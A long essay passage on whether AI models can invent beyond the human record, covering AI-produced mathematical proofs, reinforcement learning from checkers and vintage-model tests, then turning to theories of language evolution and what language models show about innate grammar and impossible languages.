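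A later proof by an OpenAI model builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists accepted it as showing that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. He guesses that a solution to the other half of the problem, which has no comparable groundwork, is still far off. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that even the first half remains open, because the official statement of the problem excludes the weak kind of existence proof that OpenAI's model produced. After the full text came out,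 he wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that he saw in it few of the new ideas the subject needs.

In November, a mathematician at Anthropic said he had obtained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article. The summary also says that researchers have verified the proof, but this is a second-hand report of an extraordinary result. The number theorist Ana Caraiani called the claimed proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people created.

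Her comment is close to the strong version of the cultural explanation, which holds that text supplies methods as well as facts and that a model can combine them in ways nobody has tried. But nearly all human mathematics also combines earlier ideas. Finding recorded ideas in a model's proof therefore doesn't show that the model stayed within the human record, unless we say the same of mathematicians.

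It also doesn't explain how the model found the right combination. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, studied the August proof about groups as he would a human colleague's and found it less novel than it first appeared. *Scientific American* attributes such results to superhuman patience in assembling pieces. Patience helps, but Epoch's collection alone contains about 113 billion possible pairs of papers, and no system could try them all on $300. A model must also be good at picking out promising pairs, and this is the part of its ability whose origin is most in doubt.

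### Deciding who had the idea

Sometimes it is easy to show that a model found an answer in the record, because anyone can read the papers that contain it. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found published solutions. Bloom's website listed the problems as open because he didn't know of a solution.

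The Navier–Stokes solution led to a dispute that is hard to settle. Infobae reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

Researchers can tell a model about unpublished findings, which a search of the scientific literature would not reveal. Suppose a research group spends years studying an enzyme and discusses its findings with a model, which then appears to discover how the enzyme works. To divide the credit, an independent reviewer would need the full record of what the group told the model and when, and the steps that led to the model's answer. If the researchers had already described how the enzyme works, the model may only have repeated or confirmed it. If they had shared measurements they could not explain, and the model found the explanation, then the model made the inference from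 their data. Real collaborations with models often fall between these two cases, as do collaborations between people.

Epoch's benchmark avoids most of these difficulties, because it fixes the prompt, the available papers and the tools in advance.

### Learning from a checker

Text is not the only place where current models could have learned which ideas to combine. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards a model for being right, even when nobody has ever written down the solution. In a common version, a program gives each of several attempts at a problem a mark of 1 or 0. Training then moves the weights in the direction

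Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

where x is the problem, yᵢ is an attempt, rᵢ is its mark and r̄ is the average mark. The gradient ∇ log p(yᵢ | x) is the change to the weights that would make that attempt more probable. Suppose two attempts out of eight are correct, so the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt counts for 0.75 and becomes more probable, while each wrong one counts for −0.25 and becomes less so. If all eight attempts fail, every term is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

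Some researchers conclude from this that reinforcement learning only draws out abilities that a model already has, since it can reinforce a solution only if the model sometimes finds it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) supported this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given many attempts. The training had made the models more reliable while narrowing the range of problems they could solve.

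Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it could solve some problems that the base model got wrong in every attempt.

A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose a solution takes six steps and a base model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will find the whole solution once in a million attempts, so practising on the problem directly is impractical. But easier problems may need only one or two of these steps. If practice on those raises the success rate for each step to 70 per cent, the model will complete all six about 12 per cent of the time (0.7⁶). The two sides would disagree here only about whether to call this a new ability, since the model could already get each step right some of the time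 but would in practice never have found the whole solution.

There is also a factual disagreement about how often base models really succeed. When a problem has a short numerical answer, a model given hundreds of attempts may reach it through faulty reasoning. Requiring proofs in Lean would remove most of this doubt, because a lucky guess doesn't produce a valid proof. A good test would give the base version of Astra thousands of attempts at the two Erdős problems that the full model solved every time. Base models are bad at using tools, though, so this one would need some training in how to write and submit a proof.

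Whichever side is right about the attempts, the marks add information that the text did not contain. People have written down both good and bad arguments, and the marks show which of the model's own arguments work. In Go, this kind of information was enough to replace human examples entirely. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) described a program that learned only by playing against itself and beat earlier versions that had learned from human games. But a Go program starts with the complete rules and a small set of legal moves, whereas a mathematical proof can involve inventing new concepts. Reinforcement learning on mathematics has so far started from models that already know the concepts people have recorded.

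A checker can help even if the model's weights never change. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has language models propose changes to a program, scores the results with a checker and builds on the best ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36. The improvements depended on both what the models had learned from text and the checker that selected among their proposals.

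If checking matters this much, we should expect models to go beyond the human record first in fields where answers are easy to check. Much of the strongest evidence does come from mathematics. No program can determine within seconds whether a diagnosis was right or a contract was fair, so in those fields a model has less to learn from besides human writing.

### Rediscovering later science

Vintage models offer another way to test for invention. Researchers could ask a model trained only on text written by 1900 to explain experiments that puzzled physicists at the time, since the answers are now known. For example, measurements in 1887 failed to detect the effect that physicists expected the Earth's motion to have on the speed of light. If the model proposed special relativity to explain this, it could not have learned the theory from Einstein's 1905 paper.

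GPT-1900 would be a natural candidate for testing whether a model can discover relativity, but it did no better than guessing on the harder school science questions, and even talkie got most of them wrong. If such a model failed the test, that would therefore be weak evidence about the limits of learning from text.

A success would need careful checking too. The researchers know the answer and could give it away in their questions. Asking "What if everyone measured the same speed of light?", for example, reveals half of the theory. They might also generate a thousand answers and pick the one that sounds like Einstein, in which case they would be making the selection, not the model. To guard against both problems, they could fix the questions in advance and mix the model's answers with rejected theories from the same period before experts judged them. Later text could also leak into the training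 data.

Even a clear success would not rule out the cultural explanation, because the model would have combined recorded ideas, as Einstein partly did. By 1900, for example, physicists had proposed that moving objects contract, an idea that became part of relativity.

The Erdős benchmark is in effect a vintage test with a very recent cut-off. Researchers can use the strongest models, and there is no risk of giving away the answers, because nobody knows them. But the benchmark covers only problems that can be expressed in Lean, whereas much of Einstein's achievement was seeing that physicists needed to rethink what they meant by time.

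### Do groups of models build on one another's discoveries?

Human culture accumulates because people learn from each other, so a group of models may be a better comparison than a single model. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) tested groups of models with Little Alchemy 2, a video game in which players combine items to make new ones, such as steam from fire and water. The game has 720 items, and many require a long chain of earlier discoveries.

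When a language model played alone and had no particular goal, it explored no better than a program that combined items at random. When it had to make a specific item, it used its knowledge of the world, since it did worse when researchers removed the items' meanings. It did much worse when the item required more steps.

The researchers then put six copies of the model in a group and told each one, in its prompt, what its neighbours had made. The copies often reproduced a neighbour's discovery only after a delay. Groups did better than a single model only when the researchers assumed that each member copied its neighbours perfectly. Under the same assumption, groups that started as three pairs, with occasional visits between pairs, did better than groups in which every member could see what all the others had made.

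The game's structure may explain this advantage. A player makes wool from sheep and scissors, which come at the ends of separate chains of discoveries. If all six members see the first promising discovery, they may all follow the same chain and never reach the other one. Separate pairs can explore different chains and combine the results when they meet. Earlier experiments with people found the same advantage for partly connected groups.

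These results don't fit well with the idea that models are good at transmission and poor at invention, because the models had trouble with both. But the results date from 2024, and the game only roughly imitates discovery. Its designers based the combinations on familiar associations, so a player who finds one is partly guessing what other people would think of.

OpenAI's October manuscripts show signs of accumulation, although nobody designed them as an experiment. Leech and colleagues report that four other manuscripts cite the result about the zeta function. Another major claim is that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions, and its proof depends on two other new results from the same release. If the results are correct, a model can evidently use its own recent discoveries to make further ones.

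A model can build on its mistakes in the same way. Retraction Watch explains that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three withdrawn manuscripts, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. Checking the faulty proof in Lean would have exposed the error before anything else relied on it, but more than half of the October results came without that check.

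## Two accounts of what language did in human evolution

Scholars of human evolution have long debated the roles of language and culture. On one account, language is an inherited capacity that changed how individuals think, and people only later used it to communicate. On the other, humans succeeded because they learn from one another so well that knowledge builds up over generations, and language let them pass on more of it. There is good evidence that people depend on culture for most of what they know how to do. Scientists have a much harder time showing how far language also shapes individual thought, because almost everyone they can study learned a language as a child.

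### One inherited operation

The computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky give the best-known version of the first account in *Why Only Us* (2016). They think the core of language is a single operation, called Merge, which takes two items and forms a set:

Merge(X, Y) = {X, Y}

Because the result is itself an item, Merge can use it again. Merging "the" and "seal" gives {the, seal}, and merging that with "ate" gives {ate, {the, seal}}. This can repeat without limit, so a person with a finite vocabulary can form any number of thoughts.

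A set has no order, which would explain why grammar depends on how phrases nest and not on which words are next to each other. In "Quietly, the hunter who waited left", the hunter left quietly, even though "waited" is closer to "quietly".

Berwick and Chomsky suggest that Merge arose from a small change in the brain between about 200,000 and 60,000 years ago. *Did Dog Domestication Contribute to Language Evolution?* reports that Chomskyan linguists believe this capacity has not changed since, although individual languages have.

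They give two main reasons for thinking Merge served thought before communication. The first is that a mutation appears in one person, who would have had nobody to talk to, so it must have helped in some other way, such as with planning. The second is that language is badly designed for listeners. In "Which seal did the hunter say he missed?", "which seal" is the object of "missed", but the speaker says it only at the beginning, so the listener has to work out where it fits. On this view, speech and sign are later additions that let people express what Merge has already built.

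The lone-mutant argument works only if Merge appeared in one step. If the ability to combine signals improved gradually, someone slightly better at it could still have communicated with everyone else. The argument from design is also open to dispute, since leaving out words that a listener can recover makes communication quicker.

### Learning from other people

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson start instead from the fact that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in most of the places where people live. In *The cultural niche* (2011), they illustrate this with John Franklin's expedition to the Canadian Arctic. In 1846 ice trapped his two ships at King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a millennium. His crew had a large library and about two years to learn how to find food, but all of them died.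 Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs, and survived with his crew.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen only six. A case from Greenland is better evidence. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who visited in 1853 and 1861 found that the group had no kayaks, bows or leisters, which are three-pronged fishing spears. They remembered these tools but could not make them until other Inuit arrived from Baffin Island in about 1862. They still had a complete human language, and presumably words for the tools, but neither their language nor their intelligence could replace the lost knowledge of how to make them.

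Sometimes individual reasoning even misleads people. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over time. A cook who stopped once the root no longer tasted bitter would be worse off than one who followed the traditional method without understanding it.

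It may seem obvious that copying helps because it is cheaper than working things out. Boyd and colleagues argue that this is not enough. In a simple model, a skill suited to the current environment is worth 10 units of food and costs 2 to work out alone, so people who do so gain 8. There is a chance u that the environment changes between generations and makes the old skill useless. If a share q of people copy someone from the previous generation, the chance R that a copier has the right skill is

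R = (1 − u)(1 − q + qR)

Suppose u is 0.1. When copiers are rare, R is 0.9 and they gain 9 units, so copying spreads. But copiers then increasingly copy one another, and their skills go out of date. Once 56 per cent of people copy, R has fallen to 0.8, copiers gain 8 units, and the population is no better off than if nobody had ever copied.

Copying therefore helps a population only if it also leads to better skills, for instance because each generation makes small improvements to the last one's bows or because people copy the most successful hunter. So if language had only made copying easier, it would not explain why human knowledge grew.

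Much of this learning needs few words. Boyd and colleagues report that in many societies children learn by watching older people, who discourage questions and rarely explain. In experiments with puzzle boxes, children copied every step they saw, including useless ones, while chimpanzees mostly skipped the useless steps. But some knowledge is hard to pass on by demonstration. Fijian women avoid certain toxic sea creatures while they are pregnant or breastfeeding, and a girl could hardly learn which ones by watching what her relatives don't eat. The women share the rules but give different reasons for them, so a few words can pass on useful knowledge without a shared understanding of why it works.

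### Pinker's position between the two

The psychologist Steven Pinker combines parts of both accounts. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), he argues that our ancestors survived by reasoning about causes and cooperating, which let them overcome the defences of plants and animals much faster than those defences could evolve. Intelligence, social life and language each made the other two more valuable, so all three evolved together.

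Language lets people teach a skill such as fishing without losing it, as they would lose a fish they gave away. Grammar also lets them report something new. Pinker estimates that if a speaker has about ten choices for each word, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences of twenty words.

Like Chomsky, Pinker thinks people inherit a capacity specific to language. But in *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche* he argues that it evolved by natural selection for communication, and he sees no need for a single large mutation. He also gives cultural evolution a much smaller role than Boyd and colleagues do, and disagrees with them about whether people usually understand the techniques they use. Users should generally know why a technique works if clever individuals invented it and explained it to others, but often won't if it improved through generations of copying.

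People both inherit methods and improvise them. Pinker quotes an anthropologist's description of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon smoking an armadillo out of its burrow. They found the other entrances by looking for smoke, and when they couldn't locate the animal, one of them pushed a knotted vine down the hole and twirled it so that the others could hear where to dig. Pinker thinks the hunters inherited some of these methods and improvised others. The manioc cook and the Fijian women fit Boyd and colleagues' account better.

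### Toddlers and apes

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues propose a more specific version of the cultural account, the cultural intelligence hypothesis. It holds that humans inherit special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these skills to acquire the rest of their abilities from the people around them. If so, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human forms of thought.

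To test this, Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved copying a solution, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do. If humans were simply more intelligent in general, the children should have done better than the apes at both kinds of task.

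| Tasks | Children (% correct) | Chimpanzees (% correct) | Orangutans (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' attention and aims | 65 | 40 | 36 |

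The averages support Tomasello's view, but they depend heavily on copying, which the researchers tested with only three trials. Without copying, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on social tasks falls from 38 points to 20. The two groups had equal average scores on physical tasks, but the chimpanzees were much better at using a stick, while the children were better at working out hidden causes. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that a general ability to understand unseen causes, including other people's intentions, might be what sets humans apart.

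The children had been talking for about a year, so the experiment can't separate the effects of language from those of inherited social skills. It does count against the idea that language immediately improves every kind of thinking. Children of this age can already combine words, yet on average they did no better than chimpanzees on the physical tasks. Berwick and Chomsky could reply that few of those tasks require combining ideas in the way Merge does.

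### Teaching people to make stone tools

*Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015) tested directly whether language helps people pass on a skill. In the experiment, 184 adults learned to strike sharp flakes from a lump of flint, as early humans did from about 2.5 million years ago. One group saw only finished flakes, and a second watched a tutor at work. In a third group, tutors could also slow down and adjust the learner's grip. Tutors in a fourth group could add gestures, and those in a fifth could add both gestures and speech. After five minutes of learning, each person took a test and then, except in the group that saw only flakes, taught the next person in a chain. The table gives estimates for the first learner in each chain.

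| What the learner had | Total quality of flakes | Usable flakes | Hits that made a usable flake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished flakes only | 13.0 | 15.8 | 3 |
| A tutor to watch | 15.7 | 18.3 | 4 |
| A tutor who could also help with grip | 15.4 | 19.6 | 6 |
| The same help, with gestures | 19.8 | 21.7 | 7 |
| The same help, with gestures and speech | 23.6 | 25.2 | 10 |

Speech helped most, and just watching a tutor helped little. Morgan and colleagues suggest that labels such as "platform angle", the angle at the edge where the hammer strikes, help learners notice details that are hard to see in a fast movement. But by the fifth learner in a chain, all the groups performed about equally well, and advice about the platform angle was among the first things to disappear. The researchers attribute this to the lessons lasting only five minutes, since people normally take years to learn this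 craft.

The participants had also relied on speech all their lives, so asking them to teach without it shows how much modern people depend on speech, but not how well early humans could have managed with gestures they used every day. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, found that people taught by speech alone did worse than those taught by gesture alone or by the two together. For this skill, speech seems to be a poor replacement for showing, though a useful addition to it.

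The earliest stone tools barely changed for 700,000 years. Morgan and colleagues suggest that people learned mainly by watching, and so lost improvements as fast as they made them. They think the makers of the more complex tools that appeared about 1.7 million years ago could teach and may have had a simple language, long before the proposed date for Merge. *The origins of language in teaching* suggests that such a language might have arisen only in our lineage because our ancestors had unusually rich traditions of toolmaking and foraging to pass on. Climate change would not explain the difference, since it should have favoured learned communication in other primates too.

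### Thinking after the loss of language

If language evolved as a channel for communication, people should be able to think without it. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) argues that they can. In brain scans, the areas that process language show little activity while people do other kinds of thinking. Some people who lose most of their language to a stroke, a condition called aphasia, can still play chess and do algebra. The New York Times (2024) describes a test in which people with aphasia saw 123 become 321 and worked out that 456 should become 654.

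Fedorenko and colleagues also argue from the design of language, but they reach the opposite conclusion from Berwick and Chomsky. According to MIT News (2024), they point to features that help a message get through despite noise or lapses in the listener's attention. Such features would be pointless if people used language mainly to think.

The linguist Jeffrey Watumull defends a view closer to Chomsky's. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* (2024), he argues that language, like art, has no purpose, and that it creates thoughts instead of expressing ones that already exist. If he means that language creates all thought, the aphasia evidence is a problem for him. Berwick and Chomsky can more easily reply to that evidence, because a stroke might damage the system that turns thoughts into words and leave Merge intact. But the more of grammar they separate from the brain's language areas,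 the harder their claim is to test with brain scans.

A more serious objection to drawing conclusions about development from these adults is that someone who plays chess or does algebra after a stroke almost certainly learned the rules through language. The evidence shows that people can use these skills without language once they have them, but not that they could have learned them without it.

### Growing up without a full language

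Deaf people who can't hear speech and whose families don't sign sometimes grow up without a full language. Spaepen and colleagues tested Nicaraguan homesigners who had trouble with exact numbers but held jobs, so a person can think and act competently in many ways without a conventional language.

Another study from Nicaragua concerns understanding other people's minds. Deaf children there created a new sign language after schools brought them together in the late 1970s, and later pupils developed it further. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009) that adults who had learned an early form of the language used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. These adults also failed a task about what a person with a mistaken belief would do, even though it was designed to need very little language. Over the following two years,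 those who learned more of the language also improved on the task.

These adults had lived among other people for decades, so ordinary social experience had not been enough. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that language merely reflects human thinking. It also gives little support to Berwick and Chomsky, since the adults had presumably inherited Merge like everyone else. They lacked something people learn from one another, whether it was the signs, their grammar or the conversations in which people use them. People deprived of language are nearly always deprived of conversation too, so their cases rarely show which of these matters.

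### Where the accounts conflict

The creation of Nicaraguan Sign Language is easiest to explain if children inherit a strong tendency to build a language, since no adult could have taught them one. Boyd and colleagues can accept this, because their account is about where knowledge comes from and allows for inherited ways of learning. Berwick and Chomsky can also accept that the Polar Inuit needed someone to show them how to build a kayak. An inherited operation could let people form complex thoughts, while culture supplied most of what they thought about.

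The two accounts mainly disagree about what made language useful to the first people who had it. The toolmaking experiments show that sharing knowledge could have been enough of an advantage for language to evolve, but not that it was the original one. Early dates for language don't settle this either, because people 1.7 million years ago could have taught one another with single words and gestures, and Merge could have arisen much later in a species that already communicated.

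Genetics might help decide between the two accounts, since Pinker expects natural selection to have acted on many genes that affect language, whereas Merge might have needed only a small genetic change. But it is hard to tell what a gene contributes. People with a damaged copy of FOXP2, the gene Pinker discusses most, have trouble with grammar and with controlling their mouths and faces, so selection on such a gene could have favoured better thinking, better speech or both.

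## What language models add to the dispute over human evolution

Language models are the first learners to master human languages without human genes. They make it harder to argue that learning grammar requires inborn rules, and they show that a powerful enough learner can get broad abilities from what people have written down. But they learn from a record that our ancestors had to create, so they are much weaker evidence about how language and culture began.

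### Learning grammar without built-in rules

Chomsky's main argument for an innate language faculty is that children hear too little to work out some rules of grammar, yet nearly all of them end up following those rules. Linguists call this the poverty of the stimulus. For example, to turn "The girl who is singing is tired" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A child who had heard only simple questions might move the first "is" instead and say "Is the girl who singing is tired?" Sentences that would show the child which rule is right are rare. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) reports that they made up 0.22 per cent of the text collected to imitate children's experience, and an earlier count found that they made up less than 0.1 per cent of speech to children.

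The psychologist Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, thinks language models have settled the dispute. He argues that they start with no rules of grammar and could fit a huge range of patterns, yet learn almost all the constructions that linguists considered unlearnable without inborn help. When he asked ChatGPT to make a question from "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain", it moved the correct "is" to the front. Some linguists had claimed to prove such learning impossible, but Piantadosi cites a theorem by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi showing that an ideal learner could find the right grammar among all computable ones from correct sentences alone.

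He also answers Chomsky's objection that a child can't learn the values of 10⁹ parameters in a childhood of 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years. But a single sentence can adjust millions of parameters at once. The objection would also rule out the existence of the brain, which has about 80 billion neurons with thousands of connections each, far more than 3 billion base pairs of DNA could specify one by one.

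Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that the real mystery is how children learn language from so few words. A child hears at most about 10 million words a year. K2-Horizon was pretrained on 22 trillion tokens, or about 17 trillion words, which would take a child 1.7 million years to hear at that rate.

Kodner and colleagues also deny that neural networks are blank slates. In an experiment they cite, several kinds of network were trained on a small dataset that fitted both a rule about how phrases nest and a rule about word order. Transformers followed the nesting rule, while some other designs followed the word-order rule. Learning theory also implies that no learner can master every computable language with realistic amounts of data and time, and Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner relies on calculations no computer can carry out. A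 child must therefore consider only some of the possible grammars. They ask what such a restriction could be if not a form of universal grammar, Chomsky's term for the inborn part of language.

They are right that a child needs some restriction, but it doesn't have to be specific to language. A preference for nested patterns could also help with planning a journey or following a tune. Piantadosi also accepts that a network's design makes some patterns easier to learn than others, so the two sides mostly disagree about how specialised the inborn part is.

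Yang, Bisazza and colleagues trained networks on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words, amounts closer to what a child hears. Transcribed speech made up about three-quarters of the three smaller collections. The researchers then tested the networks on four constructions that linguists often use to argue for innate grammar. In one, "wanna" can replace "want to" in "When do you want to laugh?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?", where someone other than the listener would laugh. Children judge such sentences much as adults do by about the age of four, though nobody explains the rule to them.

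The networks did better than chance after only 10 million words, a low estimate of what a child has heard by age five. But as the amount of text grew, they learned less efficiently than children do, though the comparison is rough because the children and the networks took different tests. The researchers also built three kinds of bias into some networks, two of them specific to language. These biases improved the networks' grammar in general but did not reliably help with the four constructions, so if children learn faster because of inborn rules, those rules differ from the biases tested.

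In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, Chesi (2025) discusses how Chomsky's school could regain a central role in the study of language, but accepts that the evidence against the poverty of the stimulus partly supports Piantadosi.

### Languages that no child could learn

Chomsky also replies that models would learn anything, so their success with English reveals nothing about people. In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, he, Ian Roberts and Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". An impossible language is one that no child could learn as a first language, for instance because its grammar depends on counting words.

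Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by turning the BabyLM text into impossible languages. They shuffled the words of each sentence, reversed all or part of it, or moved the verb's ending. To move the ending, they replaced it with a marker, S for singular or P for plural, and put the marker four words or four tokens after the verb, so that "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". In the natural version, the marker came straight after the verb. They trained five small GPT-2 models from scratch on each language and compared their perplexity on new sentences.

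Random shuffles were the hardest to learn, followed by shuffles that used one fixed order for each sentence length. Shuffles within small groups of neighbouring tokens were easier to learn. Reversed sentences were almost as easy as normal ones, and moving the endings changed the overall score very little.

To examine the endings more closely, the researchers measured the probability each model gave the marker. The probability was highest when the marker came straight after the verb. The models also learned the counting rules, but less well. When the researchers swapped internal signals between sentences with singular and plural subjects, they found that all the models tracked the subject in much the same way, though the model with the natural rule learned to do so sooner.

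Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learns natural languages more easily than unnatural ones because words that help to predict each other are usually close together in natural languages, and training on next-word prediction favours such short-range patterns. If listening to speech also favours these patterns in people, that could explain some features of human languages without an inborn grammar.

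In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. They point out that GPT-2 learned several of the impossible languages nearly as well as English. The hard ones were either random or required a separate arbitrary order for every sentence length, so any learner should find them harder.

This is clearly right about random shuffles. Ten different words can appear in 10!, or 3,628,800, orders. If the words in an English sentence more or less determine their order, shuffling them at random can add as much as log₂ 3,628,800, or about 22 bits, of uncertainty that no predictor can remove. Reversing a sentence adds none, because anyone can undo it. An ideal predictor would therefore do equally well on English and reversed English, and any difference must come from the learner. Shuffles that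 use the same order for every sentence of a given length are also reversible, but they take more learning. The reversed languages are therefore a fairer test, and GPT-2 showed only a slight preference for English over them.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment with nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. They trained GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text in each language and on six altered versions of it. GPT-2 learned the natural version more easily in 28 of the 54 comparisons. If neither version were easier to learn, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 89 per cent of the time. The natural order was easier in eight of the nine languages when the alteration swapped neighbouring words, but in only two when it reversed the whole sentence.

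Counting wins gives tiny and large differences the same weight, and many of the learning curves nearly coincided. Ziv and colleagues also split text into tokens differently from Kallini and colleagues and used other training settings, and they accept that these differences could have changed the results. But as they say, an explanation of why human languages are as they are shouldn't depend on such details. Other replications support Kallini and colleagues' findings, including *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which used English. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) reports that a 2025 comparison across several languages does too.

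Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, looked at whether the preference survives in larger models. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on an altered language than on the matching natural one. The paper does not report two of the results for Qwen2.5.

| Change to English | GPT-2, small (%) | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights (%) | Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights (%) |
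|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | +83.9 | +91.8 | +39.3 |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | +58.3 | +36.6 | +17.0 |
| Every other token first, then the rest | +30.3 | +15.0 | +10.1 |
| Reversed from a random point | +9.9 | +6.9 | +2.9 |
| Fully reversed | +1.1 | −0.5 | – |
| Verb ending four words late | +32.9 | +13.2 | +1.2 |
| Verb ending four tokens late | +8.1 | +0.2 | – |

The gap nearly disappeared in the largest model except where the order was random or badly scrambled. Jia and colleagues see this as support for Chomsky's claim that models don't distinguish possible from impossible languages. But their larger models had already learned English in pretraining before their extra training on the altered versions. An adult who knows English can learn to read it backwards, but that doesn't mean a child could learn backwards English as a first language. Testing the effect of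 size alone would require training the large models from scratch.

Researchers have also criticized the choice of languages. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, call Kallini and colleagues' ranking of impossible languages arbitrary, since no linguistic theory specifies how much worse one is than another. The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues had not compared their impossible languages with ones based on phrases. Neither a marker straight after the verb nor one four words later depends on phrases. A better comparison would test whether models learn to put the marker after the whole phrase that follows the verb, however long it is, more easily than they learn to put it four words after the verb.

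There is very little comparable evidence about people, because nobody can ethically raise a child on an impossible language, and experiments with adults can't remove the influence of the languages they already know.

Even a clear preference for natural languages would not show whether humans have an innate language faculty. The text that models learn from was written by people with whatever inborn abilities humans have. If a faculty for grammar shaped every human language, a model could learn those languages without having the faculty. Languages may also have come to suit general-purpose learners. Piantadosi cites research in which weak preferences, repeated over many generations of speakers, produced stable patterns across languages. Models therefore undermine the claim that a learner needs inborn grammar to acquire an existing language, but they can't show whether people needed it to create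 one. The children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language are better evidence on that question.

### Does grammar produce thought?

Models trained on about as many words as a child encounters usually prefer grammatical sentences but do little better than chance on simple facts about the world. Piantadosi makes a related argument that the larger models of early 2023 prove a system can acquire syntax separately from reasoning, because they wrote fluently but were easy to trip up with logic problems. Large models have since become much better at reasoning, so the small ones are now better evidence for this.

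The poor reasoning of small text-only models counts against the view that grammar is enough for general thought, but not much against Berwick and Chomsky, who think Merge arose in an animal that could already see, remember and pursue goals. Merge would have given that animal a new way to combine concepts it already had. A small text-only model has few concepts to combine, so Berwick and Chomsky could also expect it to reason badly. Rothschild, who defends Daniel Dennett's suggestion that adding language to a mind may transform it, could similarly reply that the small models had no mind before they learned language.

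It is also unclear whether these models have learned anything like Merge. Kodner and colleagues inspected the subject-verb agreement sentences in BLiMP, the test of grammar used in BabyLM. In two-thirds of them, the subject was right next to the verb. In the rest, another noun came between them, but the verb always agreed with the first noun in the sentence. A model could therefore get every sentence right by following the rule "agree with the first noun", without representing phrases. If models rely on shortcuts like this, their poor reasoning is no evidence about what real grammar does for thought, and their good scores are weaker evidence for Piantadosi's claim that they learned grammar without inborn rules.

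A better test would teach language to a network that already has skills it learned without language. Researchers could first train a network, without words, to find its way around a building, count objects and predict where other agents will go. They could then teach one copy a small language with grammar and another the same words in random order. If only the copy with grammar became better at wordless problems that combine these skills, such as finding the room with three people in it, that would support Berwick and Chomsky.

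### What a capable learner gets from the record

Large models acquire broad abilities from text written by people. Rothschild treats this as proof of what learning a language can do, but supporters of the cultural account can cite it too. Nobody built a separate system for medicine into these models, and when Rathi and Radford filtered medical words out of the training data, the models learned almost no medicine. A learner can evidently acquire broad abilities without rediscovering what earlier people knew.

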